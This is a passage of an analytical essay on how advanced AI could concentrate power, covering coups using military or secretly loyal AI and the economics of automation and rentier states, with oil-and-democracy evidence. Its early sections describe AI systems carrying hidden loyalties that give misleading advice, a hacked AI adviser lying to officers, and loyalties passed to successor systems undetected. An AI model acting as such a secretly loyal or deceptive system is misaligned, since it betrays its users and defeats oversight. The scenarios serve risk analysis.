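Success at one step makes the others easier. An openly obedient AI workforce can install secret loyalties in other AI systems, and exclusive access to the best AI helps to conceal them. Secretly loyal AI in other people's hands can then give them poor work and misleading advice, which further increases the group's advantage. This dependence between steps affects estimates of the overall risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent,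 the plot has about a 3% chance. If success at the first step almost guarantees the rest, the chance is close to 50%.

### Taking power with military AI

The most direct way to take power is to gain control of the state's own autonomous weapons. Plotters could do this openly through the chain of command, by building a secret loyalty into the AI, or by hacking the systems. Each method requires the army to have already replaced many of its soldiers with AI, though not necessarily all. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about this, but also expects AI to speed up weapons research so much that a country that holds back will fear defeat.

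Forethought gives two reasons to take seriously the possibility that a group could break into enough weapons at once, even though armies use many different systems. A group with far better AI than anyone else might find weaknesses in many systems that their defenders had missed. And if one company's AI was so good that it had designed most of the weapons, those weapons might share the same weaknesses. An army that used several suppliers and kept human soldiers in important positions would be a harder target.

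The plotters would still have to deal with the remaining soldiers, and Singh's account suggests how they might. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers hack it and have it tell everyone that the coup has broad support and is already over. The adviser serves the same purpose as the captured radio station, but it speaks to each officer privately and they are used to trusting it. The trick would fail if enough officers checked with each other or used a different adviser.

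### Building a new force

Plotters who can't take over the state's weapons might make their own. Building a private army used to be almost impossible to hide because it took years and involved thousands of people. Forethought argues that AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could manufacture the weapons, leaving no workers to report it.

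In Forethought's scenario, the company first automates its own work, then sells its services to the whole economy, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make a huge number of small drones and uses the drones against the country's leaders. Forethought considers this more plausible than the company secretly building an arsenal from the start, which would be riskier.

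This looks like the weakest way to take power. AI can speed up design far more easily than construction, and factories need land, electricity, machines and raw materials from suppliers who will notice large orders. The company would also have to build a huge industrial base in view of a government that still had an army. A head of state would have an easier task, because he could order the weapons through an official programme with little oversight and present the new force as a guard.

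### Taking power through politics

A leader with much better AI than his opponents could also try to win power through ordinary politics and then end political competition. AI could plan his campaigns, write his propaganda and look for weak points in the constitution. It could also replace officials, including those who might have objected to harsh surveillance. Forethought observes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully, for example by taking far more of his opponents to court.

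A few people could take political control without abolishing elections. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report, described a future in which the candidate who offers the most generous benefits wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people know and believe. Forethought also considers a company that outgrows the state, buying up most of the country's resources without breaking any law. The company would have to grow faster than everyone else for a long time, from a very low starting point.

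Citizens can use AI as well. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI as a crucial tool of repression that gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. But it finds that AI also helps people organise, resist and hold their governments to account, and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. Citizens benefit as long as their AI is reasonably close to the government's. If the ruler alone has AI that is years ahead, tools that expose clumsy corruption may not help citizens much.

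Taking power through politics is slower than taking it by force, which gives opponents more chances to stop it. Courts can rule against the leader, his party can drop him, and voters can remove him before he has gone too far. But the political route doesn't require robot soldiers or secret factories, and several elected leaders have greatly expanded their power this way without advanced AI. It is therefore the most credible way for someone who already governs to take power, but it is of little use to the head of a company unless he has a politician to work with.

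### Whether the government would stop the company

The strongest argument against a company succeeding in a coup is that the government would notice the attempt in time to respond. A state has police, soldiers and courts, and the company's data centres stand on its territory. These data centres are enormous, use as much electricity as a city, and can't be moved. If ministers became frightened enough, they could cut off the electricity.

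This is the main reason *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post from Forethought's newsletter, considers company leaders a smaller danger than heads of government. The post estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of those percentage points, while most of the total involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company.

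These figures combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. They also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Someone who gave those two conditions together a 50% chance would halve the 23% to about 12%, then add any risk from cases where the conditions fail. The order of the routes is more informative than the exact numbers because it rests on an argument that others can check.

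In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) gives reasons to doubt that argument. Cotra argues that governments will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's AI becomes vastly better than all others, nothing else can defend against it, and the state has to rely on the company's product for protection from the company. If that AI obeys the chief executive, the government is like one staffed entirely by foreign double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. The data centres would still be easy to find, but switching them off might also disable the country's defences, or provoke an attack that the army could not stop.

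Cotra describes what could happen if AI progress is very fast, and gives no probability. The 23% estimate covers both slower and faster progress. The two views could both be right if a company can overpower its government only after a sudden burst of progress, and such a burst is fairly unlikely. They differ most on whether the government would notice and act before it came to depend on the company.

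Ordinary competition law would probably be too slow to respond to a burst of AI progress. Forethought points out that complex antitrust cases often take many years, that US law permits a monopoly if the company has done nothing anti-competitive, and that a chief executive can hide the company's size behind subsidiaries and allies. Governments can act much faster in an emergency by seizing a company or shutting it down, but only if they know about the emergency.

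In September 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the General Assembly that power was passing from governments to a handful of companies and individuals, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*. But a minister can't learn from such a general warning what a particular company's newest model can do. A week later, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a commitment at the White House that they called morally binding. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties. Görgen is a critic of the industry, but these details matter for the objection because a government that receives no reports may learn of a dangerous lead too late. He also notes that OpenAI had just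 confirmed, months after it happened, that its agents accessed websites of two US government bodies.

On balance, the objection is good as long as progress is slow enough for people outside the company to follow. It becomes much weaker if the company can gain years of progress in a few months and keep its best models to itself, because the government's weapons only help if someone decides to use them in time.

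### When the government is the danger

A government strong enough to stop the company could also take it over. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch would then control which models companies release and much of what developers train them to value. As Linch says, that brings its own danger of concentrated power.

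A head of government who gained control of the leading AI would face fewer obstacles than a company chief. He could use secrecy laws to limit who knows about the strongest models, and he already has some authority over the army, the police and the ministries. He also has less to fear from the government, because he leads it. The remaining obstacles are those who can refuse him, such as judges, legislators, generals and his own party.

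Nationalisation also leaves open who controls the AI day to day. It could remove the danger of a private company but create a single project through which one person could seize power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the US government merges all frontier development into one project and puts a scientist, Nathan Reeves, in charge. He replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him, and has it pass on a secret loyalty to him to every later system. No outside organisation can detect this loyalty, because the project is far ahead of all its competitors. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the army's robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders.

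An autocrat has already removed or subdued most of the people at home who could refuse him, but he would still have to overtake the democracies in AI, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by months. To get ahead, he would have to steal the leading developer's methods, benefit from a slowdown elsewhere, or build chips and power plants faster. He would then need to dominate countries that have armies and nuclear weapons. Forethought suggests that a state with superintelligence might do this by preventing others from developing it, inventing weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or keeping its economy growing faster than everyone else's for long enough.

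A democratic leader and an AI company could also seize power together, without any such contest between states. The company would supply AI that nobody else has, while the leader would supply legal authority and an army, and could tell regulators not to intervene. A coup by a company alone is unlikely because the government should stop it, but here the government is the company's partner. However, the partners have good reasons to distrust each other. The leader could nationalise the company once he no longer needed its founder, and the founder could give the government AI that was secretly loyal to the founder. Until AI had replaced the people in both organisations, any of them might also reveal the plan, and the leader might lose an election before it succeeded.

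## Why rulers have needed workers, and what automation changes

Whether the diffusion route would take power from ordinary people depends on why rulers ever shared power with them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave the best-known formal answer.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), divide society into a small elite that governs and a majority of citizens who have no formal say. Citizens can still strike, demonstrate, riot or, at the extreme, revolt. The elite can repress them, placate them with better policies, or give them the vote. Elites usually give up less by changing policies than by accepting democracy, which makes it puzzling that they ever extended the vote.

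Their answer is that elites could not make believable promises. Large groups are hard to organise, so they can seriously threaten an elite only occasionally, perhaps after a war, a harvest failure or a depression. An elite in danger will promise to share its wealth, but it has no reason to keep that promise once the danger has passed. Citizens know this and want something that will outlast the crisis. J. R. Stephens, who campaigned for universal suffrage in nineteenth-century Britain, saw the vote as a way for working men to secure a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner. Earl Grey, the prime minister, opposed universal suffrage, but he told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his more limited reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

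Economists call this a commitment problem. When it awarded the 2024 economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) used the same reasoning to explain why harmful economic institutions persist. People don't believe an elite's promise to reform these institutions, because the elite would profit from breaking it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) had used the idea to explain why inequality, after rising with industrialisation, often fell once more people could vote.

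Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a compact version of the model. Let θ be the elite's share of national income, and μ the share of the economy that a revolution would destroy. The model assumes that a revolution always succeeds and that citizens then divide whatever is left. They receive 1 − θ of the original income if they stay quiet and 1 − μ if they revolt, so revolt pays when

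θ > μ

In words, the elite is in danger when it takes more than a revolution would destroy.

Now suppose the elite offers transfers. Let B be the most that citizens could gain from taxes and transfers in one year, as a share of national income. Let q be the chance that they can organise a revolt in any given year, and β the value they put on next year's income relative to this year's. The elite pays only in years when it feels threatened, so transfers prevent a revolution only if

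μ ≥ θ − [1 − β(1 − q)] × B

If citizens can vote, they can collect B every year, so the condition becomes μ ≥ θ − B, which is easier to meet.

In a hypothetical country with a national income of 100, the elite receives 60. A revolution would destroy 50, and transfers could give citizens another 20 a year. The threat of revolution arises one year in ten, and citizens value next year's income at 90% of this year's. The table shows the income citizens can expect per year, with later years counting for less.

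| What happens | Citizens' income |
|---|---|
| The elite concedes nothing | 40 |
| The elite pays transfers only when threatened | 43.8 |
| Citizens revolt | 50 |
| Citizens get the vote | 60 |

These citizens would reject the promise of transfers and revolt, but they would accept the vote. If they could threaten the elite every year, transfers would also bring them 60 and they would not need the vote. Acemoglu shows that an elite can promise somewhat more if citizens are sure to revolt at the next opportunity after a broken promise, but even then it can credibly offer only a limited amount.

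The remaining option is repression. It destroys lives and property, may bring foreign sanctions, and can fail, in which case the elite loses everything. Elites in the model choose repression when they expect to lose less from it than from democracy. They will accept greater losses from repression when inequality is greater, because poorer voters would take more from them under democracy.

In this model, automation makes revolt more attractive if it moves income from workers to the owners of AI, because θ rises. If the elite receives 95% of income, citizens could double theirs by revolting, even if the revolt destroyed 90% of the economy. People without work also have less to lose, and they might capture factories that run without their former owners. Automation therefore weakens citizens in this model only if it also makes revolt nearly impossible or repression very cheap.

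In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that European elites shared wealth and power partly because unrest would have disrupted industrial production. AI and robots could keep production going during unrest, while AI surveillance suppresses dissent and virtual entertainment distracts people from politics. He presents this as a worst case that deserves attention, not as the most likely outcome. This scenario also requires governments to have automated much of their police and army, so a slow rollout of military AI would protect citizens against it as well as against coups.

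Other economists explain the spread of the vote differently, and automation would matter less under some of their theories. Acemoglu's slides mention a theory that elites sometimes widened the vote to reduce clientelism, the costly practice of buying political support with favours. Elites could still want to reduce clientelism if nobody worked. According to another theory, elites extended the vote because they profited from a better-educated workforce, and automation would remove that reason.

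### What a strike is worth to a ruler

Citizens don't need to threaten a revolution to have influence. Suppose a state has revenue of 100, of which 80 depends on citizens' work. A general strike has a one-in-four chance of success and would halve that part of the revenue. The ruler's expected loss is a quarter of 40, so concessions worth up to 10 pay for themselves. As a formula,

largest worthwhile concession = p × h × W

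where p is the chance that the strike succeeds, h is the share of work-dependent revenue it would stop, and W is that revenue. If automation reduces W to 10 and nothing else changes, the limit falls to 1.25. A ruler who would have agreed to schools costing 8 now has no financial reason to.

Workers can also lose leverage while they all still have jobs. If surveillance halves the strike's chance of success, the limit on concessions in the original state drops from 10 to 5. If the ruler can break the strike for 4, he has no reason to concede more than 4.

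Leverage can also pass to a small group. Suppose a few thousand technicians keep the automated part of the economy running, which supplies the other 90 of revenue. If they had the same chance of success and could halve that revenue, they could win concessions worth up to 11.25, more than the whole workforce could before. But they might ask for higher pay for themselves instead of schools for everyone, and their leverage would last only until AI could do their work too.

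The calculation covers only what a ruler gains financially from being generous. He may also be generous because he fears losing an election, respects the courts or cares about his people. Workers' labor can also give them some protection even if they have no right to strike. Carvalho observes that feudal lords forced peasants to work but also protected them, because the lords could not grow their own food.

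### When the state lives on a few companies

A rentier state gets most of its money from a resource or a few firms, not from taxes on its citizens' work. Drago and Laine argue that AI could turn today's diversified economies into rentier states. They say powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can help remove leaders from power. Schools, roads, fair courts and support for small businesses make citizens more productive, so a government that pays for them collects more tax later. An oil state gets its money from oil, so it only needs to spend enough on infrastructure and workers to keep the oil flowing.

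In an automated country like Veldland, educating a child would no longer produce a future taxpayer. The government would get a better return from chips, power stations and data centres, and it might fall behind foreign competitors if it spent its money on citizens instead.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a country's taxes on AI companies and their largest customers approached the shares that oil supplies in those two countries, that would be a sign the country was becoming a rentier state.

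They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. Oil states still need people to work in the oil fields, the ministries and the army, whereas AI and robots could eventually replace those workers too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. But a government's source of revenue does not by itself determine how it behaves. Oil states have treated their people very differently from one another, and Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, shares its wealth widely.

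Some Gulf monarchies built welfare states after threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such concessions would protect people in an automated economy, because rulers could return to repression later. This is the commitment problem Acemoglu and Robinson describe, and it would be worse if surveillance and drones had made another revolt less likely.

The comparison with oil is incomplete because oil can't bargain, whereas the owners of an AI company can lobby, threaten to move abroad or refuse to sell. Carvalho expects governments to lose income tax revenue just as more people need welfare, and therefore to make a deal that gives the AI sector a say in public spending. He adds that AI companies could cut off a country's access to their systems, which would amount to a national strike. The power to stop the economy would then have passed from the workforce to a handful of executives. The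 strength of this threat depends on how many suppliers there are. It would be weak if any country could run advanced AI cheaply, which Carvalho thought more likely after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025.

### How lost influence could spread

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from the state to the economy and culture. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output and workers receive about 60% of that output, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI takes over the work and households receive a smaller share of income, they will have less influence over what the economy produces. Beliefs and customs have also needed people to sustain them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such a belief in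 circulation.

Voters can restrain companies, and public opinion can restrain governments. People usually hope that such influence of one area on another will protect them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can also do harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising against limits on automation, then use the higher profits to pay for more.

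If a government taxes AI and supports people who have lost their jobs, they keep an income but could become more dependent, because they need the government more than it needs them. Expectations can also speed up automation. Students and employers who expect AI to take over an occupation will invest less in training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to automate.

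Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to believe that each of these links exists, but they don't estimate how strong the links are, and the outcome depends on their strength. Suppose citizens lose 10% of their original influence, and each loss leads to another half as large. The losses of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20%, which is serious but leaves citizens with most of their influence. If each loss instead leads to another at least as large, they eventually lose all of it. Opposition from people who lose their jobs could keep the links weak.

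### Steady wages and a vanishing share

None of this requires mass poverty. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive, falls to zero while total wages end up higher than before AI. His two main assumptions are that AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. A particular job may still take so much computing power that a person does it more cheaply.

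He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which doesn't have to. Energy, logistics, science and national security are probably bottlenecks. The arts, fine dining and possibly his own profession, academic economics, may be accessory. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing economy. People may keep some accessory work entirely to themselves, or do bottleneck work alongside AI.

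Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, the value of a person's work depends on how much computing power it saves. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Workers together earn A × H, and their share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). In the example below, A is 1 and H stays at 100 while computing power grows.

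| Computing power | Total wages | Total output | Labor share | Fall in output if half of all workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

Workers in the last row earn as much as those in the first, but total output would barely fall if half of them stopped working. In today's economy, a strike leaves machines idle, so it can cost an employer far more than the strikers' wages. In Restrepo's economy, the machines keep running, and the employer loses only what the strikers would have produced. The loss is 50 in both rows, but the government in the last row has fifty times the tax base and can easily wait for the strikers to give up.

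To prove that total wages don't fall, Restrepo imagines that some workers leave and set up an economy without AI. They could produce what they did before, so in a competitive market workers as a whole can't earn less by staying. He acknowledges that the proof fails if people and AI compete for something scarce, such as land. Drago and Laine cite a gloomier estimate by Matthew Barnett, who sees about a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045, partly because a growing share of output could go to fixed resources such as land. Even in Restrepo's model, some workers lose. If computing power is plentiful and AI learns to do one task after another, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly, and people whose jobs are hard to automate earn a temporary premium.

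The same growth makes it easier to support workers generously. In the last row of the table, the owners of computing power could double every worker's income by giving up about 1% of total output. A modest sense of duty, or a small chance of losing an election, might be enough to persuade them. Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor competition between countries has a natural stopping point, and point out that great-power tensions have risen sharply at a time of record wealth. Both arguments have some merit. Rulers who don't need their citizens may still support them, but citizens would have little power to object if that support ended.

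### Voters who don't work

Pensioners are a counterexample, since governments listen to them even though they can't strike. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and that higher Social Security benefits explain the whole decline. The US Treasury expects the government's obligations over the next 75 years to exceed its planned funding by $79.5 trillion, and Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people, account for 95% of that gap. Carvalho calls this welfare state unsustainable but politically impossible to dismantle. If votes can protect such expensive programmes for people who have stopped working, they might protect everyone else too.

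But pensioners live among people who work. Their children pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the ministries, and most workers hope to draw a pension one day. Acemoglu and Robinson think democracies tend to last because they are hard to overthrow. Parties and trade unions have a stake in the system and will fight for it, and the majority may have more control over the army than in a dictatorship. Automation could weaken the unions and replace the soldiers, making democracy easier to overthrow.

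An elite might also leave elections in place and work around them. In another model in Acemoglu's slides, the rich can spend money to gain political power outside elections. When citizens gain the vote, the rich spend just enough extra to cancel its effect. They also spend more when there are fewer of them and when they have more to gain, and both would probably be true of the owners of an automated economy. But if democracy makes such spending less effective, citizens do better with the vote than without it. Pensioners are therefore good evidence that people can keep political influence for decades after they stop working, but weaker evidence that they could keep it in a country where hardly anyone works.

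### Citizens who own the machines

If income goes to the owners of capital, citizens could support themselves by owning some of it. Drago and Laine partly support this idea, because they expect money to become more powerful once it can buy expert work without having to find and persuade talented people. A household with enough shares in AI companies could live well, but most people depend mainly on their work, and Drago and Laine think a large redistribution of wealth is unlikely. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse or epidemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice.

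Ownership also gives people less leverage than work does. A worker can stay at home and halt production, but a small shareholder who objects to a policy can do little alone except sell the shares, and the data centre keeps running. Shareholders can vote out a company's directors if their shares carry votes and enough of them act together. They also need courts and police to protect their property from whoever controls the AI. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's point that new companies may overtake the ones people own today. England's landed aristocrats owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

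### Jobs that AI might leave to people

Earlier waves of automation always led to new jobs. Carvalho argues that this time may be different because the machines of the industrial revolution mainly replaced physical work, and people moved into jobs that required more thought. AI competes with them at thinking, so they may have no more demanding jobs to move into. He concedes that new jobs may appear again. Restrepo's model can't settle the question, because it starts from a fixed list of tasks and assumes that AI eventually learns them all. If new kinds of essential work kept appearing, and AI took years to learn each one, people could remain indispensable for much longer. That would require AI to learn new work more slowly than people can retrain, even though a company can copy a trained AI system and has to teach people one by one.

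People may also prefer a human for some work, however good AI becomes. Restrepo expects care work, therapy and hospitality to keep offering meaningful jobs, but at wages that stop growing. Drago and Laine argue that demand won't be enough to preserve such jobs. For example, parents may want a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no reason to pay for one. Their argument fails if parents can pay for teachers themselves from dividends or benefits, or if their votes still count enough to make the government pay.

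Work that matters little to the economy can still matter a lot in politics. Restrepo suggests that the work of courts may be accessory, since output could grow without more of it. But a judge who rules against the government can stop it from doing something unlawful, if the police obey the court. A country could fully automate its farms and offices and still require human judges, election officials and army officers. These people would have little economic leverage, but a would-be autocrat would still need their cooperation.

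### How complete automation has to be

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how far automation will go, and where.

| Claim | What it assumes about automation |
|---|---|
| Citizens lose almost all leverage from their work | AI and robots do nearly all essential work, including repairs, power supply and security |
| Votes are enough, as they are for pensioners | The economy may be fully automated, but people still run elections, courts, police and the army, or the AI that runs them obeys the law |
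| Citizens can live on capital | Automation may be complete, but whoever controls the AI still respects small owners' property |
| New jobs will appear | Automation stays incomplete because new essential tasks appear faster than AI learns them |
| People will want human service | AI may do all essential work, but customers have money from another source |

Citizens' leverage would shrink long before automation was complete. If automation stopped when 40 of the state's 100 in revenue still depended on citizens' work, the largest concession worth making would be 5, half the original amount. Citizens would be weaker, but the government would still have good reason to listen to them. The darkest forecasts therefore depend on AI progress continuing until automation is almost complete, the assumption that *Why do we need social singularity* criticises. But a pause would help citizens only while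 it lasted, and a government that had already automated its police might listen to them less than we would expect from the revenue figures alone.

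## What history and current data show about labor and political power

Oil countries come closest to a historical test of the theory that rulers listen to people whose work they need. An oil field can supply most of a government's income while employing very few people. If the theory is right, governments funded by oil should give their citizens less say than similar governments funded by taxes.

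### Oil and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether a country's reliance on oil predicted how democratic it was five years later, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a percentage of national output, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. Oil countries differ from others in many ways, so he adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the year and the country's earlier democracy score.

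Each percentage point of output from fuel exports lowered the later score by about 0.035. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, where these exports made up about 45% of output, the drop was roughly 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals lowered the score slightly more per percentage point. The effect was largest in poor countries. In Ross's model, an oil find worth $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

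Exports of food and other crops did no such harm. This fits the theory of labor leverage, because farming needs far more workers than mining for the same export income. But Ross points out that farming also rarely earns much more than it costs, and that the money usually goes to private producers instead of the state. His comparison therefore can't show whether the difference came from farm workers' leverage or from governments having less export revenue to spend.

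Ross's article reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. This weakens his evidence, because some oil countries may be undemocratic for reasons much older than their oil, and comparing different countries can make those reasons look like an effect of oil.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this their main objection to earlier research. Using data going back to 1800, they followed countries as their resource wealth grew or shrank, and found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 45 were unaffected or better off and that eight might have suffered.

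Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about the period before the 1970s. For most of that time, few countries produced enough oil to study. No country produced $100 worth per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. A few Western companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

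The political effect appeared after that change. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person. The effect remained when Andersen and Ross used fixed effects. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo's count of 53 countries had no comparison group. Most of the world became more democratic over the period, so oil may have slowed democratization even in a country that became somewhat more democratic.

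*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive.

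Democracy scores began to rise, on average, at about the time oil production began to fall, as the theory predicts if rulers make concessions when they need their citizens' taxes again. This timing is harder to explain by long-standing differences between countries. Some other event might have coincided with the peaks in production, but this is less likely because the peaks came in different years. Even so, the former big producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

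Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil makes autocracies last longer. One analysis that pooled 29 studies found a clear negative effect on democracy. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. For countries that were already democracies, some researchers find that oil makes them more stable, and others find no such benefit.

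Some researchers doubt that even the conclusion about autocracies holds generally. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula account for most of the effect. They note that Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and think oil may have helped some new democracies survive. Ross's 2001 figures partly support them, since the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60%, but did not disappear, once he treated the peninsula separately. Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* reports continuing disagreement about whether a general curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Their *Ballots over Barrels* finds that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not transformed its politics as the theory predicts.

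If income from AI works like income from oil, it is more likely to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies. That is only partly reassuring, because billions of people already live under autocracies and some democracies are young and insecure.

### Institutions that came before the wealth

Norway was a stable democracy long before it had oil, and it remained one afterward. Ross notes that large oil finds had no visible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. But all three were already rich, and his model predicts only a small effect in rich countries. Norway's experience therefore can't show whether its institutions or its wealth protected its democracy.

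Botswana is a better test because it was very poor. According to *An African Success Story* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001), it had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates at independence in 1966. It later relied on diamonds, and in 1995 mineral exports made up 35% of its output, the highest figure on Ross's list. Yet it held free elections throughout, and between 1965 and 1998 its income per person grew faster than any other country's.

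Acemoglu and colleagues think the explanation begins before colonial rule, when commoners in the Tswana tribes could criticise their chiefs and make suggestions. British rule was light enough for these customs to survive. Botswana held its first elections in 1965, about a decade before much diamond money arrived. In 1967 a new law transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the state, although the main diamond mines were on the land of President Seretse Khama's tribe. In 1975 the government renegotiated its agreement with the mining company De Beers and got half the profits.

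Botswana's ruling party responded to voters both before and after the diamond money arrived. After a poor result in 1969, it began investing heavily in rural infrastructure before the next election. After another setback in 1994, it lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, even though the government had long had a large income that depended on few workers. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that the same party won every election, that inequality was as high as in South Africa, and that the government treated minorities such as the San harshly.

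They call their explanation a conjecture, because they could not test it statistically. Other causes may have mattered as much as the old limits on chiefs. Many of the first politicians owned large cattle herds, so they profited from the roads and veterinary services that helped farmers. Diamonds also brought in so much money that no powerful group wanted to risk its share by fighting over the rest. The owners of an automated economy might not have a similar reason to invest in services that ordinary people use.

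In 2024, Botswana's voters removed the party that had governed since independence. Motseta (2024) reported in *Seismic change in Botswana* that President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the final results, with his party in fourth place in the parliamentary elections. His government depended much less on its citizens' work than most governments do, yet it left peacefully when they voted it out.

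The same result also has a less reassuring interpretation. Reuters' *Botswana's BDP party loses power in election, local media report* (2024) attributed the defeat to anger over economic stagnation linked to a decline in the diamond trade. *The Decline of the Botswana Democratic Party After Nearly Six Decades of Rule* (Ratsiripe-Sekgwa, 2026) adds that the party had previously been sensitive to the possibility of losing power. The party may have kept voters content while diamond revenue was plentiful, then lost their support when it fell. A government that drew its revenue from AI might go much longer without such a slump.

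Existing institutions that can handle one amount of wealth may also be too weak to handle a larger one. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's *Institutions and the Resource Curse* studied economic growth in 42 countries that exported a lot of natural resources. In the half with weaker institutions, countries that relied more on resources grew more slowly, but there was no significant relationship in the other half.

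In their model, business people either produce something or try to grab a share of the resource income, for example through corruption. Let λ be the amount of resource income that a producer receives for each dollar that a grabber receives. Everyone chooses to produce only if λ is at least

λ* = R ÷ (R + P)

where R is the total resource income and P is the total profit from production when everyone produces. If R is 20 and P is 80, producers need to receive at least 20 cents for each dollar a grabber gets. If R is 80 and P is 20, they need 80 cents. The larger the prize, the better the institutions have to be.

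The model explains economic growth rather than democracy, and AI would raise the profits from production as well as the income available to seize. But the same reasoning might apply to politicians who choose between governing well and taking that income for themselves. Norway's oil exports were about 13% of its output in 1995, and institutions that coped with that might not cope if a few AI companies earned half of the national income.

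### How far AI resembles oil

Ross argues that minerals can support a rentier state because they earn much more than they cost to extract, the state captures most of this profit, and extraction employs few people. In a highly automated economy, AI would also employ few people. Whether it earned large profits would depend on competition, since several companies with equally good models would have to cut prices and leave most of the benefit to customers.

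The state's share of the profits from AI is the least certain factor. A government can seize an oil field, but AI companies can shift their profits abroad. The history of oil suggests that the state's share matters a great deal, because oil did little harm to democracy before 1980, when foreign companies kept most of the profits. If a government captures the profits from AI, its officials may no longer depend on citizens. If the companies keep the profits, the government will still need to tax other people, but the companies will have more money to spend on influencing it.

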